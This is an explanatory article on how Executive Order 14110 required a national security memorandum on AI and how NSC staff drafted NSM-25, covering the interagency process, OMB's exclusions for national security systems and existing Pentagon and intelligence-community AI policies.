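# How Executive Order 14110 Required a National Security Memorandum on AI, and How It Was Drafted

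## Executive orders, national security memoranda and the gap in the rules for government AI

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), on October 30, 2023. The order gave federal agencies many tasks with deadlines, from testing tools for powerful models to visas for foreign engineers, and many of these tasks concerned the government's own use of AI. The order barely addressed AI inside the computer systems that serve weapons, military command and intelligence work. Instead, Section 4.8 gave White House staff 270 days to propose a separate national security memorandum on it. Biden signed the resulting *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, on October 24, 2024.

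### Two kinds of presidential directive

An executive order is a published, numbered directive from the president to the executive branch. The White House filed the AI order with the Office of the Federal Register the morning after Biden signed it. The Federal Register, the government's daily journal, published it on November 1. Anyone could read the order's deadlines and check whether agencies met them.

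A national security memorandum is also a directive from the president to the executive branch, but it deals with defense, foreign policy or intelligence, and the president decides how much of it the public sees. Every president since Truman has issued a series of such documents, some classified and some not, according to *National Security Memorandum 2* (2021) by John Bellinger, who was the National Security Council's legal adviser under George W. Bush. The names change with the administration. Biden's national security memoranda (NSMs) replaced the first Trump administration's national security presidential memoranda (NSPMs), as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"* (2021). President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI is therefore called NSPM-11.

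Even a directive's title can be secret. The Federation of American Scientists' list of directives from Trump's first term gives only a number for NSPM 6. The National Archives lists directives that the government has declassified in full, in series going back to the Truman administration, but generally leaves out appendices and attachments. The White House published the main text of NSM-25 and kept an annex classified.

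The two instruments differ much less in legal force. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect whether or not it is called an executive order. Both bind agencies, and neither can override a statute. Under Section 13(c), the order on AI creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If an agency missed a deadline or ignored a safeguard, it was up to the president and the White House staff to correct it.

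A later president can cancel either kind of document with a signature, but must cancel each one separately. Directives from earlier administrations stay in effect until a president rescinds or supersedes them, according to the same Federation of American Scientists list. For example, Trump's January 2025 memorandum on the organization of the National Security Council states that it "prevails over any prior" presidential guidance on the subject (White House, 2025). So when Trump revoked the order on AI that same month, this did not automatically cancel the memorandum written under it.

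### How the National Security Council settles a text

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022) explained that people use "NSC" for the council, for its staff and for the process by which the White House settles disputes between departments. By statute, the council's members are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. The Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise it.

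Each president arranges the committees beneath the council as he likes. Biden kept his predecessors' layered structure in National Security Memorandum 2 (NSM-2), which he signed on February 4, 2021. Most work starts in an Interagency Policy Committee, where officials at about the rank of assistant secretary handle one region or topic and a member of the NSC staff chairs. The deputy national security advisor convenes the next level, the Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of the departments concerned. The National Security Advisor convenes the Principals Committee, made up of the department heads. ExecutiveGov's *White House Memo Outlines Structure of National Security Council* quotes NSM-2's description of this committee as the "senior interagency forum" for national security policy. The president chairs the full council and makes the final decision.

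According to the Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, the layers exist so that departments can work through their disagreements before a paper reaches the president, and so that every department with a stake is heard. If, for example, the Defense Department and the Justice Department want different wording on when a commander may rely on an AI system, the staff member chairing the meeting looks for a sentence both can accept. If there is none, the deputies take up the dispute, then the principals. It goes to the president only if none of them can resolve it.

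NSM-2 also included more officials in the NSC's work, which mattered for AI because it involves many agencies. Biden was the first president to make the director of the White House science office a regular member of the council, and he allowed the secretary of commerce, the national cyber director and others to attend when the topic was relevant to them. The NSC's legal adviser became a full member of the Deputies Committee. Bellinger thought the arrangement could become unwieldy, with more than 20 officials in the room if everyone came and more than 40 if each brought an aide.

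The National Security Advisor, a post that Jake Sullivan held from 2021 to 2025, directs the NSC staff and coordinates the committees. For example, an earlier public directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Countering Biological Threats* (2022), made the advisor the lead for coordinating and reviewing biodefense policy through the NSM-2 process. The Senate does not confirm the advisor, and Congress does not routinely hear testimony from the advisor or the NSC staff. Some observers want that changed, while others hold that a president is entitled to confidential advice from close aides. Outsiders learn little about a draft while it moves through the committees.

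Section 12 of the order made the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, who works on the president's whole agenda, chair of a new White House AI Council. The council was to coordinate agencies' work on AI policy and ensure they carried out the order on time. Its 28 named members included the National Security Advisor and most of the cabinet. Section 4.8 put the National Security Advisor, who ran the security committees, and the Deputy Chief of Staff, who was responsible for the rest of the order, jointly in charge of the proposed memorandum.

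### What counts as a national security system

The boundary between the two sets of AI rules is the term "national security system," which the order adopted by reference from a law on information security. NIST's *national security system*, a glossary entry from the federal standards institute, gives the definition. The term covers an information system that an agency, or a contractor or other organization on its behalf, uses or operates, and that meets at least one of several tests. A system qualifies if its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities, making or breaking codes for national security, or the command and control of military forces. It also qualifies if it involves equipment integral to a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfillment of a military or intelligence mission. Whatever its function, a system qualifies if the government protects it at all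 times under procedures for classified defense or foreign policy information.

A network that carries a general's orders to units in the field counts as a national security system, but an ordinary Army payroll program does not, even though soldiers depend on it, because the "critical to the mission" test excludes routine business applications such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. According to Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), this exception applies only to that test. A payroll program that the government kept classified at all times would still be a national security system.

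Whether the definition covers a system depends more on the system and its use than on which department runs it. The Pentagon runs many systems that fall outside the definition, and a civilian department can run some that meet it.

### The budget office's rules and what they left out

The order made the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, responsible for guidance on agencies' everyday use of AI. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB 150 days to issue the guidance, which had to include minimum practices for uses that affect people's rights or safety. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed it on March 28, 2024, the 150th day.

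*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), usually cited as M-24-10, required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Its strictest requirements applied to two classes of AI. AI is "safety-impacting" when its output drives an action or decision that could significantly affect, for instance, human life or critical infrastructure. It is "rights-impacting" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. For both classes, agencies had until December 1, 2024 to assess the likely impact, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it and set up continuing monitoring. Otherwise they had to stop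 using it. OMB could grant an extension of up to a year. A Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but had to report the waiver to OMB.

OMB's guidance on government AI did not cover national security systems. Section 10.1(i) of the order excluded AI used as a component of such a system from OMB's initial guidance and assigned it to the memorandum required by Section 4.8. Section 2(c) of the guidance, M-24-10, implemented the exclusion in one sentence, with a footnote that pointed to the forthcoming memorandum. The draft that OMB (2023) released for comment two days after Biden signed the order already contained almost the same sentence, so the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies did not win the exclusion during the comment period.

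A second exemption, in Section 5 of M-24-10, released the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices, even for AI outside national security systems, and only encouraged them to follow the practices. The Defense Department received a narrower exemption. It did not have to list its AI uses individually, but it did have to apply the minimum practices to its ordinary business systems.

In the meantime, departmental policies, each with its own scope, applied to national security AI. The same footnote in M-24-10 listed the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, its directive on autonomy in weapons, and the intelligence community's AI ethics principles. The White House had not yet issued a common set of required practices. When NSM-25 appeared, the trade publication MeriTalk observed that White House guidance on AI had until then covered only systems outside national security.

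### One face-recognition tool in two agencies

Suppose a civilian benefits office buys a commercial program that compares two photographs of a face and estimates whether they show the same person, and uses it to check applicants who log in to its website. M-24-10 presumes that using biometrics to allow or deny access to online benefits services is rights-impacting. Unless the Chief AI Officer documents a reason to conclude otherwise, or grants a waiver, the office must test the program under real conditions and check whether it makes more errors for some demographic groups than for others. If the office cannot adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the program for its decisions. It must tell applicants when the program leads to a refusal and, where practicable, offer a human review. It would normally also have to let people choose a human check instead, but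 that duty does not apply where the AI is used solely to prevent or detect fraud, and an identity check is a borderline case.

An intelligence agency buys the same program to match faces in photographs from abroad against its files. Because the system's function now involves intelligence activities, it is a national security system, and Section 2(c) excludes it from M-24-10. The agency does not have to provide the error comparison, the notice or the human review under those rules, though a false match could do the person in the photograph far more harm than a failed login. If the agency used the program only to sign its own employees in to an unclassified personnel system, Section 2(c) might not apply, but Section 5 would still exempt the agency from the minimum practices.

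Harder cases lie in between, such as a face database that both immigration officers and intelligence analysts search. In several of the 208 public submissions on the draft, commenters worried that an agency could claim the exclusion for a system with only a trivial security purpose, and they named law enforcement and immigration as the likely areas. Some asked OMB to cover shared systems explicitly. OMB kept the exemptions unchanged. In its published response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), it cited Section 10.1(i) and argued that agencies could not apply the label lightly, because the statute limits the grounds for it and older directives impose governance requirements and stringent cybersecurity controls on any system that carries it.

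OMB was right that it could not use guidance under the order to regulate what the order had excluded. Its reassurance is weaker, because cybersecurity controls protect a face database from intruders but do not protect people who are misidentified using it. For that kind of protection, OMB referred commenters to the national security memorandum, which the White House had not yet finished in March 2024.

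## What Section 4.8 ordered, clause by clause

Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110 is about 260 words long. It gave two officials a deadline and a list of subjects for the memorandum, but left most of the rules' content to the drafters.

### Purpose, officials and deadline

The section begins with its purpose, "a coordinated executive branch approach to managing AI's security risks." At the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* in June 2024, Maher Bitar, who coordinated intelligence and defense policy on the NSC staff, said the memorandum was meant to give agencies uniform guidance as far as possible. The purpose clause mentions only risks, but later sentences also cover AI's benefits.

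The National Security Advisor and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy were to oversee an interagency process, but Section 4.8 did not specify which office would write the first draft or what would happen if the two officials disagreed.

The proposed memorandum was due on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order was issued on October 30, 2023. Ben Buchanan, the White House special advisor on AI, gave the same date on the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that June.

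### A duty to propose

Section 4.8 required the officials only to develop a "proposed" memorandum and submit it to the president by the deadline. The order set no date for the president to sign or publish the memorandum, and did not require him to sign it. The law firm Covington likewise says the officials had to "develop and submit" a memorandum.

For civilian AI, the order set a deadline for OMB to issue guidance, so agencies would have rules to follow once OMB met it. The deadline in Section 4.8 was only for giving the president a draft. Officials would have met it even if he rewrote the draft or left it unsigned for a year.

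By contrast, the order excluded national security systems from OMB's guidance whether or not the president signed a memorandum, and it provided no fallback. Without a signed memorandum, AI in those systems would have remained under the departments' own policies.

### Which AI and which agencies

The memorandum had to cover AI that forms part of a national security system and any other AI that serves "military and intelligence purposes." For example, software that forecasts how many spare parts the Army's trucks will need serves a military purpose, but it is probably a routine logistics application and so may not be a national security system. OMB's guidance left out only national security systems, so the software could fall under both OMB's rules and the memorandum, and the order did not settle which would prevail.

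The order also defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The mandate therefore applied to older software that recognizes objects in drone video as well as to the large language models behind chatbots.

Section 4.8 named the Defense Department, the State Department, the Intelligence Community and "other relevant agencies." That last phrase had to cover agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, which does both national security work and ordinary law enforcement, and the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons. Bitar expected the memorandum to apply to the Energy Department and its laboratories and to parts of Homeland Security, the Justice Department and the FBI. It would not direct the companies that supply these agencies with AI.

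### Paragraph (a): adoption and safeguards

Paragraph (a) required guidance on the "continued adoption" of AI to advance the national security mission, so the drafters were not asked to decide whether agencies should adopt AI. The guidance had to include "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices" for uses that may affect people's rights or safety. The order doesn't define assurance or risk management. Assurance generally means gathering evidence, such as test results, that a system works as intended. Risk management means working out what could go wrong, reducing the danger and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

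The wording required the memorandum to direct specific practices, so encouraging them or only telling agencies to use AI responsibly would have fallen short. But Section 4.8 did not list any practices. Section 10.1(b)(iv) did for civilian agencies, including public consultation and checks on data quality. The memorandum's drafters could choose a different or shorter list.

The memorandum's drafters also had a choice about whom to protect. Paragraph (a) covered "United States persons and, in appropriate contexts, non-United States persons," while OMB's mandate concerned uses of AI that affect "people's rights or safety," with no mention of nationality. In the rules for US intelligence agencies, a US person is generally a citizen or permanent resident, and the term also includes many American companies and associations. The order does not define the term or specify the contexts in which protecting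 anyone else is appropriate.

The distinction between Americans and foreigners matters for an intelligence agency that matches faces in photographs from abroad. The memorandum had to direct safeguards if a false match could affect an American's rights or safety, but if it could affect only foreigners, the drafters could decide that the context was not "appropriate" and omit them. The agency may not know someone's nationality until it has identified them. Testing the program's error rate before use would protect both groups, but an agency could limit notice or a right of appeal to Americans.

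The distinction matters more in war, because most of the people American military action endangers are foreign. Read literally, paragraph (a) allowed the drafters to omit safeguards for foreign civilians near a target an AI system had proposed. The law of war would still protect those civilians, but it does not prescribe how to test software.

A year later, officials emphasized competition more when describing the mandate. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024), one official said the president had ordered the memorandum to keep the country's edge over rivals while building effective safeguards. Section 4.8 does not mention an edge over rivals. Another official argued that clear limits speed up adoption, because agencies experiment less when they are unsure what law and policy allow. That would be a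 good reason to put adoption and safeguards in the same paragraph, but the order does not state it.

### Paragraph (b): other countries' AI

Paragraph (b) required the memorandum to direct continued actions against "adversaries and other foreign actors" whose use of AI could weaken the Defense Department or the Intelligence Community or interfere with their goals. One example would be a foreign military using AI to find weaknesses in American command networks. The paragraph also covered any other foreign use that endangers the security of the United States, its allies or its partners. This could include a criminal gang using a chatbot to write malicious code and attacking an ally's hospitals.

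The paragraph names no country and prescribes no measures, so the drafters could choose among intelligence collection, export controls, cyber defense and other tools. It also does not cover Americans who misuse AI in the United States.

Bitar described two components of the memorandum, one governing the government's own use of AI and the other protecting the country from foreign use. The first calls for more openness than the second, because people outside government can check whether an agency follows a safeguard only if they know what it is, while publishing a plan for monitoring an adversary's AI would help the adversary. Section 4.8 let the White House decide what to classify.

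### The rules already in place

The memorandum had to "take into account current efforts" to govern AI for national security systems. Section 4.8 did not list these efforts or require the drafters to keep them. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) discussed the order alongside the Pentagon's ethics principles for AI and an international declaration on military AI. The intelligence agencies had their own principles, and the Pentagon also had a directive on autonomous weapons.

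The Pentagon's five principles, adopted in February 2020, call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, "responsible" means that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. A reliable system must have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department must test it for them. AQMeN's *US Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a summary by a British academic network, says people must be able to disengage or deactivate a governable system if it shows unintended behavior.

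Crowell & Moring's *The JAIC Rolls Out DoD's Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) pointed out that the principles apply both in and out of combat. But they do not specify how much judgment is appropriate or how many errors are too many. A 2022 strategy affirmed the principles. In June 2023, however, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

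The U.S. intelligence agencies released six principles of AI ethics in July 2020. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called them "Version 1.0" and presented them as a complement to the Pentagon's. The six principles commit the agencies to obey the law, protect privacy and civil liberties, and provide "appropriate transparency" to the public. *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* says they are "intended to guide personnel," and an accompanying framework helps staff decide whether and how to buy, build or use a system. The principles do not ban particular uses of AI or require an agency to stop using a system that fails a test.

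Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is more concrete. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them.

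The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it exempts some from the senior review, such as certain human-supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. It does not cover cyber weapons, or analysis software such as a program that picks out possible targets in satellite images for a person to assess. It binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

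The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was the State Department's effort to persuade other countries to accept similar standards. The department launched it in February 2023 and revised it that autumn. Countries that endorse it agree, among other things, to review the legality of military AI, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and to test systems and be able to switch them off. Around 60 had signed up by October 2024, according to officials on the White House call. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The revised version dropped the February version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

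These documents still did not cover every agency in Section 4.8. A border agency that ran AI on a classified system, for example, was part of neither the Pentagon nor the Intelligence Community, so only its own department's policies applied. Except for weapons, the documents mostly described how agencies should behave without specifying tests that a system had to pass. The drafters therefore could not meet paragraph (a) simply by copying existing policy, but they did intend to build on it. When a moderator at a Council on Foreign Relations event in June 2024 asked Bitar which uses the memorandum might prohibit, he pointed to the Pentagon's existing directives as the best available guide.

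### The report on open model weights

Section 4.6 of the order, which had the same 270-day deadline, concerned powerful general-purpose models whose weights are widely available, for example because the developer has posted them online. Weights are the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Anyone who has them can study the model and build on it, but can also remove its safeguards. The secretary of commerce had to consult the public on the risks, benefits and possible regulation of these models, then submit a report to the president, based on that input, with policy recommendations.

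Like the memorandum, the report required by Section 4.6 was for the president, and the section did not require its publication. But Section 4.6 gave companies, academics and civil society groups the right to comment on model weights before the report went to him. Section 4.8 required only an interagency process, so the White House did not have to invite outside comments on the memorandum or show outsiders a draft.

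Section 2 of the order directed agencies to take into account the views of industry, academia, civil society and others "as feasible" when they carried out its tasks. Section 4.8 did not prevent the White House from asking for such views, and it left the officials in charge to decide whether and how to do so.

Other parts of the order required publication. The Treasury had 150 days to issue a public report on how financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks from AI, and the president's council of science advisers had to publish its report on AI in research. Secrecy is a good reason not to require publication of an entire national security memorandum. It is a weaker reason to omit consultation, because the government can ask which uses of AI it should prohibit without revealing what its systems can do.

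### Why the order left these rules to a second document

No official explanation is known for why the memorandum was a separate document. Sections 4.8 and 10.1(i) do not give a reason. Bitar and the officials on the October 2024 call explained what the memorandum was for, but not why the order could not have contained the same rules.

In *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, Klare (2023) wrote that the order deferred full consideration of national security "in recognition of the issue's complexity." He did not attribute this to an official, so it is probably his own interpretation. It is plausible, since the memorandum's drafters had 270 days and OMB had only 150.

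The White House was willing to address some national security matters in a published order. Buchanan said the order covered "some national security, but not a ton," according to the transcript of *International AI Policy* (2024), an event at the Washington think tank CSIS. For example, the order required the Pentagon to run a pilot project using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in national security systems, and to commission a study of AI and biosecurity. It left out rules for how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI.

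President Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in the federal government set a precedent by excluding national security and defense uses. It noted that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies already had their own principles. A memorandum also let the president publish the safeguards while keeping the plans against adversaries in a classified annex. Both considerations may have influenced the White House, but no public evidence shows that either was decisive.

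## How the National Security Council drafted the memorandum

The NSC staff ran the drafting of the memorandum, almost entirely in private, in the year after Biden signed the order. No draft, meeting record or written comment from a department is known to be public. Most of what outsiders know comes from the officials, who gave a few interviews about the work in 2024, held a press call the evening before the release and have given more interviews since. They were fairly open about who took part and what they wanted to achieve, but said very little about what the departments disagreed on.

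### The people and their posts

Section 4.8 identifies only the two overseers, Jake Sullivan and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy Bruce Reed. How they divided the work is unknown. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, Sullivan recalled bringing the national security agencies together to ask what they were doing to adopt AI. Reed's part is harder to establish. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), Buchanan, a former White House special advisor on AI, credited Sullivan, Reed and the president with giving the staff "top cover," or political backing, but he was talking about his White House work in general and did not describe anything Reed did on the memorandum.

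Two NSC officials, Maher Bitar and Tarun Chhabra, spoke publicly about the draft while working on it. Ellen Nakashima of the *Washington Post* interviewed them at the Council on Foreign Relations on June 24, 2024, and introduced them as at the center of the effort. Bitar was the coordinator for intelligence and defense policy and also handled counterintelligence policy. Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security. Sullivan said on the podcast episode *Are the US and China in a Tech War?* that he created the NSC's first technology directorate because he wanted an "engine room" for technology policy. Chhabra later joined the AI company Anthropic as its head of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

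Buchanan was a director for technology and national security on the NSC staff before he became special advisor. By December 2024 he was working in the office of the White House chief of staff, where Reed also worked. He had ties to both offices that Section 4.8 put in charge, although no official has described him as the link between them. He has said only that "we worked on" the memorandum.

At CSIS that month, the moderator told Buchanan that an earlier panelist thought the order and the memorandum read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that the same people had written both. His reply suggests that the two drafting teams overlapped heavily, but he was defending the consistency of the policy and did not name the drafters.

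Joshua Geltzer, the NSC's legal adviser under Biden, worked on the memorandum. In an interview with O'Connor in *National Security in the Modern Age* (2026), he called it a "fascinating and meaningful project" but did not say which parts he worked on. Tantum Collins may also have been involved. His Penguin Random House author page says he handled AI issues as a director in the technology directorate, which makes some role likely, but it does not mention the memorandum. Who wrote the first draft remains unknown.

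### An unusually large "small group"

The work was under way by March 2024. In an interview that month, The Cipher Brief's *White House Top AI Advisor on Disinformation, China Threats*, Buchanan said the White House was working on the memorandum with other agencies. He invited the public to hold the White House to its deadline at the end of July. On the White House press call of October 23, 2024, an official said the policy process had lasted "the last year or so," which would mean it began around the time the order was signed.

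Bitar said the drafters called their meetings a "small group," which in NSC usage normally means a meeting restricted to the few officials who need to be there. He joked that this was the largest small group imaginable because so many agencies belonged to it. He did not say how many there were or list them all.

He also said the size made the work difficult because the agencies have different missions, and some have computing infrastructure and custom-built models that they need to keep using. Bitar put the Defense Department at one end of the range and the U.S. Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid programs, at the other. A testing rule written for software that finds vehicles in satellite images would make little sense for an aid office that uses a chatbot to summarize project reports. A rule loose enough to cover both uses might not require much testing.

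Bitar outlined a solution in which agencies would evaluate risk in the same way, and possibly share a list of prohibited uses, while each agency could adapt the rest to its own work. He also wanted agencies' systems to work together, so that the rules would not leave each agency with tools that no other agency could use.

Bitar also said the task was complex because the drafters had to finish the rules for the government's own AI and the measures against foreign AI together. He said the staff were "driving very hard to get this done in time" and expected to succeed, though he promised publication only for "this summer."

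How the group settled its disputes is not public. The draft presumably went through the usual NSC committees, since it would bind many departments, but no official has said which committees approved it, what they changed, or whether any question reached the president.

### What the drafters said they wanted in June 2024

Officials gave their fullest account of the memorandum at the June event, before the text was final. Bitar said the memorandum should help national security agencies keep the country's advantage in AI and adopt the technology "responsibly, but also ambitiously." Chhabra made most of the argument for urgency.

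Chhabra argued that governments, unlike companies, don't get regular feedback when they are slow to adopt a useful tool. A slow company loses business to its competitors and soon notices. An intelligence agency or an army may learn that a rival has adopted AI faster only when the rival uses it in an operation or on the battlefield. Chhabra called this "strategic surprise" and argued that agencies had to experiment early to avoid it. He said the instruction to press them came from Sullivan.

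The argument depends on AI tools being good enough to confer an advantage, and the drafters did not assume they always would be. Both men said agencies should keep their older, specialized systems where those worked well, and Chhabra added that this would hold down costs. An audience member from the military's Indo-Pacific Command asked about AI that produces wrong or misleading results when dealing with foreign languages and cultures. Bitar answered that any tool would have to meet the intelligence agencies' existing standards for analysis, and that analysts should not use it as a crutch. Experiments were supposed to show both where AI helped and where it failed.

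Chhabra also wanted the government to plan for the AI of two or three years ahead rather than for the models of mid-2024. He distinguished the AI that the military had used for decades from large general-purpose models, which he called a new paradigm. This distinction became central to the signed text, and Buchanan later explained why to ChinaTalk. He said that when people at the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies are urged to adopt AI, many reply that they have used it for a long time and even paid for much of the early research. The drafters thought this was true but missed the point, so they wrote that a shift was taking place within AI. Chhabra's remarks indicate that they had settled on this emphasis, at least in outline, a month before the deadline.

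Bitar said the drafters would also address the theft of American AI models in the memorandum, although Section 4.8 called for action against foreign use of AI and did not mention theft. He said the government could help AI companies with physical security, vetting and protecting staff, cyber defense, and awareness of foreign intelligence methods. Chhabra said officials and the leading firms broadly agreed that the firms needed to do more.

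That left open how much the government should do. In March, Buchanan had told The Cipher Brief that American companies handle much of their own cybersecurity, and he doubted that AI firms would want government staff defending their systems from the inside. Bitar placed more emphasis on what the government could contribute. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can warn a company about a spy without running its network. Export Compliance Daily's *New AI Nat'l Security Memo Coming This Summer, US Officials Say* reported that week that Nakashima also asked about export controls on model weights, and that Chhabra gave no clear answer.

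The drafters also wanted to bring more people with technical skills into government. Chhabra thought many would come for a few years if enough of their colleagues would understand the technology. Bitar pointed to slow security clearances, slow hiring and low pay. He conceded that the memorandum could only begin to address these problems, because some would need legislation.

### The lawyers' group

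The Pentagon had run covert influence campaigns on commercial social media, where the terms of service mostly forbid fake accounts. Nakashima asked whether the memorandum would make defense agencies obey those terms. Without saying yes or no, Chhabra answered that AI is a tool, and that the memorandum would not displace the law and policy that already govern what agencies do abroad. On this view, the drafters were adding rules about AI to existing rules about intelligence, war and privacy, not reconsidering whether an operation was acceptable.

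This approach needs lawyers who can say what existing rules require when an agency uses new software. On the October press call, one of the two unnamed officials said that a "lawyers group" was working in parallel with the policy process. Its job was to make sure that agencies complied with all existing law and to deal promptly with new legal questions raised by AI. One such question might be whether a privacy rule written for human analysts reading files also applies when a model searches the same files.

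The official mentioned the group when answering a question about error-prone commercial AI tools and Americans' personal data. The official used the present tense, so the group was still at work after the president had signed, and it may have been advising on how to carry out the memorandum as much as on how to write it. Its members, its chair and any opinions it wrote are unknown. Geltzer's post makes him an obvious candidate to have led it, but he did not mention the group to O'Connor. He did describe the NSC's own legal team, which traditionally consists mostly of lawyers on loan from the Defense, State and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies. If the parallel group drew on similar people, the departments could influence the text through their lawyers as well as their policy officials.

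### Contacts with AI companies

The drafters relied on private companies for much of their knowledge of the technology. Buchanan said in March 2024 that the government had invented nuclear weapons and radar but not the current generation of AI, so the White House valued talks with company executives and engineers about what the systems could do. He said it was also talking to academics and civil society groups.

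Sullivan gave a similar account on The Cognitive Revolution. He met the leaders of all the frontier AI companies, as well as investors, academics and technologists who doubted the companies' predictions. Demonstrations of the models impressed him more than descriptions had. He said he used AI tools much less in office than afterwards, partly because government is slow to adopt new technology and classified networks raise legal difficulties.

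Companies that sell AI have an interest in persuading officials that it is powerful and that the government should buy it soon. Sullivan's meetings with skeptics would have partly offset this. Both he and Buchanan were describing how they learned about AI in general, and neither said that a company had seen or commented on a draft. The available evidence therefore shows that the companies had access to the people overseeing the memorandum, but not whether they influenced its wording. Civil liberties groups sent their requests to the White House in a letter.

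In September 2024, the White House chief of staff, the director of the National Economic Council and Sullivan met the heads of AI companies, chipmakers, data center builders and electric utilities. Buchanan said at CSIS that they discussed what was slowing the construction of data centers and power supplies, and that the White House held the meeting before the memorandum came out "because we knew it was coming." The signed text made the chief of staff responsible for coordinating work on faster permits. The proposed text had been due in July, so the meeting was probably held to prepare for that work rather than to consult on the draft.

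### A public text with a classified annex

The drafters had decided by June 2024 to publish as much of the memorandum as they could. Bitar said it would be unclassified "to the greatest extent possible" because they were trying to address many audiences. A classified portion would cover other work they expected from the agencies.

He did not name the audiences, but CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* (2024) suggested four: federal agencies, American AI companies, allied governments, and rivals such as China and Russia. A secret directive would have reached only the federal agencies. Companies cannot plan around a policy they are not allowed to read, and allies may be more willing to join a policy if they can see the reasons for it.

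CSIS thought the administration had explained its strategy inadequately when it restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. The published justification focused on China's military and its weapons of mass destruction, which some allies found too narrow for such a large change in trade policy. The memorandum later gave the broader reason, the strategic importance of frontier AI. When Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, raised this with Buchanan in December 2024, Buchanan was not convinced that an earlier explanation would have changed much. He doubted that allies look to dense export regulations for an administration's thinking, and he noted that Sullivan had given a speech on the subject in September 2022. The Netherlands and Japan had in any case adopted their own controls after the United States acted. Buchanan's reply weakens the claim that allies needed this particular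 document, but it supports the general case for explaining strategy in public.

Officials described the classified annex only in outline. On the October call, one of them said it "primarily addresses adversary threats." The memorandum's opening section says that the annex covers additional sensitive issues, "including countering adversary use of AI" (White House, 2024). Neither description rules out other subjects. Bitar may have hinted at one in June, when he said he could speak less freely about how the government finds out what other countries are doing with AI. He mentioned the classified portion immediately afterwards, so the annex may well contain instructions on intelligence collection.

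The public cannot tell whether the annex deals only with rivals or also affects how American agencies may use AI. The annex's length is also unknown.

### A separate Framework that is easier to amend

The White House put most of the detailed rules for agencies' own use of AI into a companion document, the Framework, and released it on the same day as the memorandum. In June, Bitar and Chhabra had spoken of only one memorandum, which would contain a governance structure flexible enough for different agencies. It is unknown when the drafters decided to split the text or who proposed it.

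The purpose of the split is better established. According to CSIS, one reason was that the two documents have separate update procedures and the Framework is easier to amend. CSIS did not attribute this to an official, but it fits what officials said elsewhere. Bitar had wanted a structure that was "future-proofed to the extent possible," meaning it could adapt as the technology changed. On the October call, an official said the Framework would need continuous updating because agencies would inevitably run into problems. The official added that the drafters had tried to make changes possible "in real time."

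The arrangement resembles a legislature passing a statute and leaving the details to regulations. If an agency found that a test required by the Framework did not work on a new kind of model, officials could replace the test through the simpler procedure without changing the overall strategy. If the test were in the memorandum, the president might have to sign a new directive.

The two documents also differ in scope, which may have been another reason to separate them. CSIS noted that the memorandum concentrates on frontier AI, while the Framework applies to all AI systems. A facial recognition program from 2018 has little relevance to a strategy for competing over the most advanced models, but its mistakes can still harm people. With two documents, the drafters could write a strategy about frontier AI and still cover older systems with the safeguards that Section 4.8 required.

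A safeguard that is easy to amend is as easy to weaken as to improve, so people outside government would have had less assurance that a protection they read in October 2024 would still apply a year later. The drafters chose adaptability over permanence. The rapid change in AI is a good argument for making technical tests easy to amend. It is a weaker argument for doing the same with prohibitions, because the reasons for forbidding a use such as the unlawful suppression of free speech do not depend on which model an agency has bought.

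### The comparison with NSC-68

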